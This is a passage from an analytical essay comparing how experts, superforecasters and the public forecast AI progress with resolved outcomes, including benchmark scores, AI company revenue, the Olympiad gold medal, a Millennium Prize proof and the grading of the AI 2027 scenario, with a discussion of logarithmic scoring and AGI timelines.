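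Some tests would do much less to settle the disagreement. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

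Experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about its effects. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress would become ten times as fast. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme results.

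There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have changed the medians considerably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. But they fit the findings of the collaboration on risk, where the two sides had similar expectations for many of AI's abilities but very different expectations about the consequences.

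## What resolved forecasts show

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, revenue and specific achievements, and many of those forecasts have resolved, meaning that we know the outcome. Most of the resolved forecasts of AI capabilities were too low. Whether that should change anyone's AGI date depends on whether people who are good at predicting next year's test scores are also good at predicting AGI.

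### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran one of the first contests. In August and September 2021, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. Forecasters somewhat underestimated progress in understanding video and overestimated progress on images altered to fool the model.

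The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier. But the timing doesn't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

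Forecasters can learn from such surprises quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks these forecasts about equal to Metaculus's, followed in order by those of the AI experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament, the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The tournament had no 2023 question, so the ranking compares its forecasts with later Metaculus forecasts instead of actual results.

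Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected HLMI soon, answered a survey about the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
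| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue the most, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. The companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many of the forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

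LEAP's panelists made a larger error in forecasting FrontierMath scores, over a longer period. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, in 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AGI, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI reached 94% by September 2026. He had expected 97% by 2030, but only 32% by the end of 2026.

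Even forecasts for a few months ahead have been too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd notes that the figure was already $100 billion in July.

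### Scoring one outcome

The 2022 tournament asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups thought it unlikely, so it may seem that neither did much better than the other. The logarithmic score shows how much better the experts did:

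penalty = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score gives no penalty to someone who gave the actual outcome 100%. The penalty is one point for a forecast of 50%, two for 25%, and one more for each further halving. Like the squared score, it rewards people for stating what they really believe. But the squared penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit and is infinite for someone who gave the actual outcome 0%.

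| | Chance given to the gold medal | Penalty after AI succeeded | Penalty if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.44 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 3.54 | 0.13 |
| Difference | | 1.90 in the experts' favour | 0.10 in the superforecasters' favour |

The experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so the medal favors the experts' view by that factor. AI would have to fail on about 20 similar questions for the superforecasters to make up for this one success.

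The experts also did better on the tournament's three benchmark questions. They gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the questions are independent, and all four depended on how fast language models would improve. If they amount to a single question, the ratio is nearer to the average of the four, about 2.8.

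Across all 38 resolved questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on other topics. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

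### The Millennium Prize problem

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives their median estimate as about 2054. On 8 September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of these problems, along with a version in the programming language Lean that a computer can check.

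OpenAI's staff were surprised too. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company tried its new model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

Respondents may not have thought carefully about the 2054 estimate, since it is seven years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI. Both dates could be right, because people had not solved these problems either, but few respondents can have had a clear reason to think that machines better than every mathematician would need several more years to solve them.

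Other forecasters were also too slow, though by less:

| Forecaster | Date made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | By late 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | After October 2024 | Median in 2035 |

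The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company solved the problem 20 months after he spoke, so giving his statement more weight would have improved the low forecasts.

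Some low forecasts were right. In clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. On X, Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve such a problem in 2025.

LEAP's question for 2027 will probably resolve "no", even though AI had the proof in 2026. Mayland explained to the Forecasting Research Institute that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts it. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so it can't accept the proof before September 2028. Scores on this question therefore depend more on reading the rules than on understanding AI. Mayland noticed the rule, gave 2% for 2027, and will lose 0.03 points. Someone who foresaw the proof but ignored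 the rule and gave 90% would lose 3.32 points.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires a solution by an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. People could dispute whether the system operated independently, because OpenAI can't rule out that data from two mathematicians who used its products on closely related problems helped to improve its models.

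### Executives and *AI 2027*

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata, a LessWrong user who collects AI predictions every year, judged this false as of September 2025. Commenters disagreed about whether he meant lines of code, useful code or code at large companies. By May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. On a generous reading, which counts only code at his own company, Amodei's forecast was at least eight months late, but he was right that AI would write a growing share of code.

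Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata marks this mostly false. Most of the predictions about 2025 on jessicata's list of public claims overestimated AI, but such a list is a poor sample of what people believed, because people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the next year. Amodei's claim at Davos in January 2025 is still open. He expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

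The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction with what happened. In February 2026 they estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

The results differed a good deal between measures. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the group's model from April 2025, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph it had published, because the graph contained an error. The group's overall result is 58–66% when it averages over categories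 and 75% when it averages over individual predictions.

The scenario appeared in April 2025 and has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months later. Dividing by the pace gives the corrected dates:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Months after April 2025 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21–33 | January–December 2027 |
| 75% | 28–44 | August 2027–December 2028 |
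| 65% | 32–51 | December 2027–July 2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their version of the last row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that everything moves at one pace, but AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario in February and ahead of it in the group's November estimate. Still, the scenario, which many people dismissed as fantasy, matched the first 18 months of events much more closely than most surveys did.

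### Todd's comparison

In an October 2026 article, Todd compares the forecasts of several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

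That rule is loose because it allows anything from perfect accuracy to a threefold delay. Company leaders rarely give probabilities, so Todd's ranking of them is a judgement, though a plausible one.

The ranking also depends on the choice of questions. Most of Todd's concern benchmark scores and revenue, which have grown unusually fast. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the best known from before ChatGPT, gave dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics advanced more slowly than those respondents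 expected, while language and programming advanced faster.

In one of Todd's examples, LEAP panelists underestimated how much people would use AI but overestimated how fast that use would grow. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the true figure as 5.7%. LEAP had told them that the figure for November 2024 was 2%, so they expected the share to double. Researchers later revised the 2024 estimate to about 4.1%, which means the share grew by about 40%.

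Checking forecasts before their deadline creates another bias. If an expert predicts 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, a score of 94% in 2026 proves the forecast too low. A forecast of 97% can't be proven too high until the end of 2030, because the record might still reach it. If a panel's forecasts are too low on ten such questions and too high on ten others, anyone who checks after a year will find only errors where the forecast was too low.

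The questions are also closely related. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so forecasts of FrontierMath, coding scores and time horizons were all too low. The formula for forecasters who copy each other also applies to questions, so ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

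Economic questions take longer to resolve. Like most forecasters, Todd expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* described overall effects on employment as small in late 2025, though it cited some evidence of less entry-level hiring in occupations most exposed to AI.

These successes are weak evidence of who forecasts better, because nearly everyone expected little change. If an optimist gave little change a 95% chance and a sceptic gave it 99%, the sceptic comes out ahead by only 0.06 points, compared with a gap of 1.9 for the Olympiad. Predicting no change is often a good strategy. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, or that of predicting that current trends would continue.

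### Whether short-range accuracy carries over to AGI

The case for changing one's AGI date starts from the fact that forecasters who were too slow about AI's abilities were often using the same picture of AI for their long-range forecasts. The tournament's forecasts of whether Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI exists (20.5% from superforecasters and 46% from AI experts) show how large the change might be. Suppose that a reader began by trusting the two groups equally and now adjusts that trust according to their records:

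| Evidence the reader counts | Odds in favour of the experts | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or all 38 resolved questions | About 1 to 1 | 33% |
| The Olympiad alone | 3.7 to 1 | 41% |
| All four AI questions, treated as independent | 65 to 1 | 46% |

Whether to favour either group depends on which questions seem relevant. If forecasting is a general skill, the questions on hydrogen prices count too, and there is no reason to favour either group. For AGI, it seems better to assume that forecasting depends on understanding AI and to count only the AI questions, but that leaves just four closely related results. This method also can't give a figure above 46%, even though the experts themselves predicted slower progress than occurred.

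Direct tests have found little relationship between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions and their longer-term views. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. That result concerns beliefs about risk rather than timelines, and few of the questions were about AI.

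These results make sense if forecasters can have different reasons for expecting HLMI to arrive late. High benchmark scores in 2026 are evidence against the views of someone who expected slow progress on benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence against the views of Erdil, whom Epoch AI cites as an example of a forecaster who doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to progress towards HLMI.

A benchmark record shows what AI does best, while AGI under LEAP's definition requires strong performance in every non-physical occupation. Progress on FrontierMath that the median LEAP expert expected to take about five years took roughly one. Dividing the wait for AGI by five as well, which would move the panel's median from 2050 to about 2031, assumes that AI's slowest-improving abilities will beat expectations by as much as one of its fastest-improving.

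Forecasters may have already corrected for their past errors, so a reader who adjusts for those errors may overcorrect. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. In 2022, superforecasters had predicted the slowest progress, but by the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years before the experts expected it.

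LEAP may eventually provide better evidence, because the same people answer both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics. If those panelists expect AGI much earlier than the rest of the panel, others would have good reason to move their dates earlier, though separating skill from luck would still take several years of varied questions.

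For now, forecasters' reasons are more useful than their scores. In 2025, many of LEAP's pessimists about the Millennium Prize argued that current AI could not make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs, and several thought these would require entirely new designs. Anyone who predicted AGI in 2050 for that reason should now choose an earlier date. This doesn't apply to someone who chose 2050 because they expected AI to have trouble learning a job over many months, since none of these forecasts tested that.
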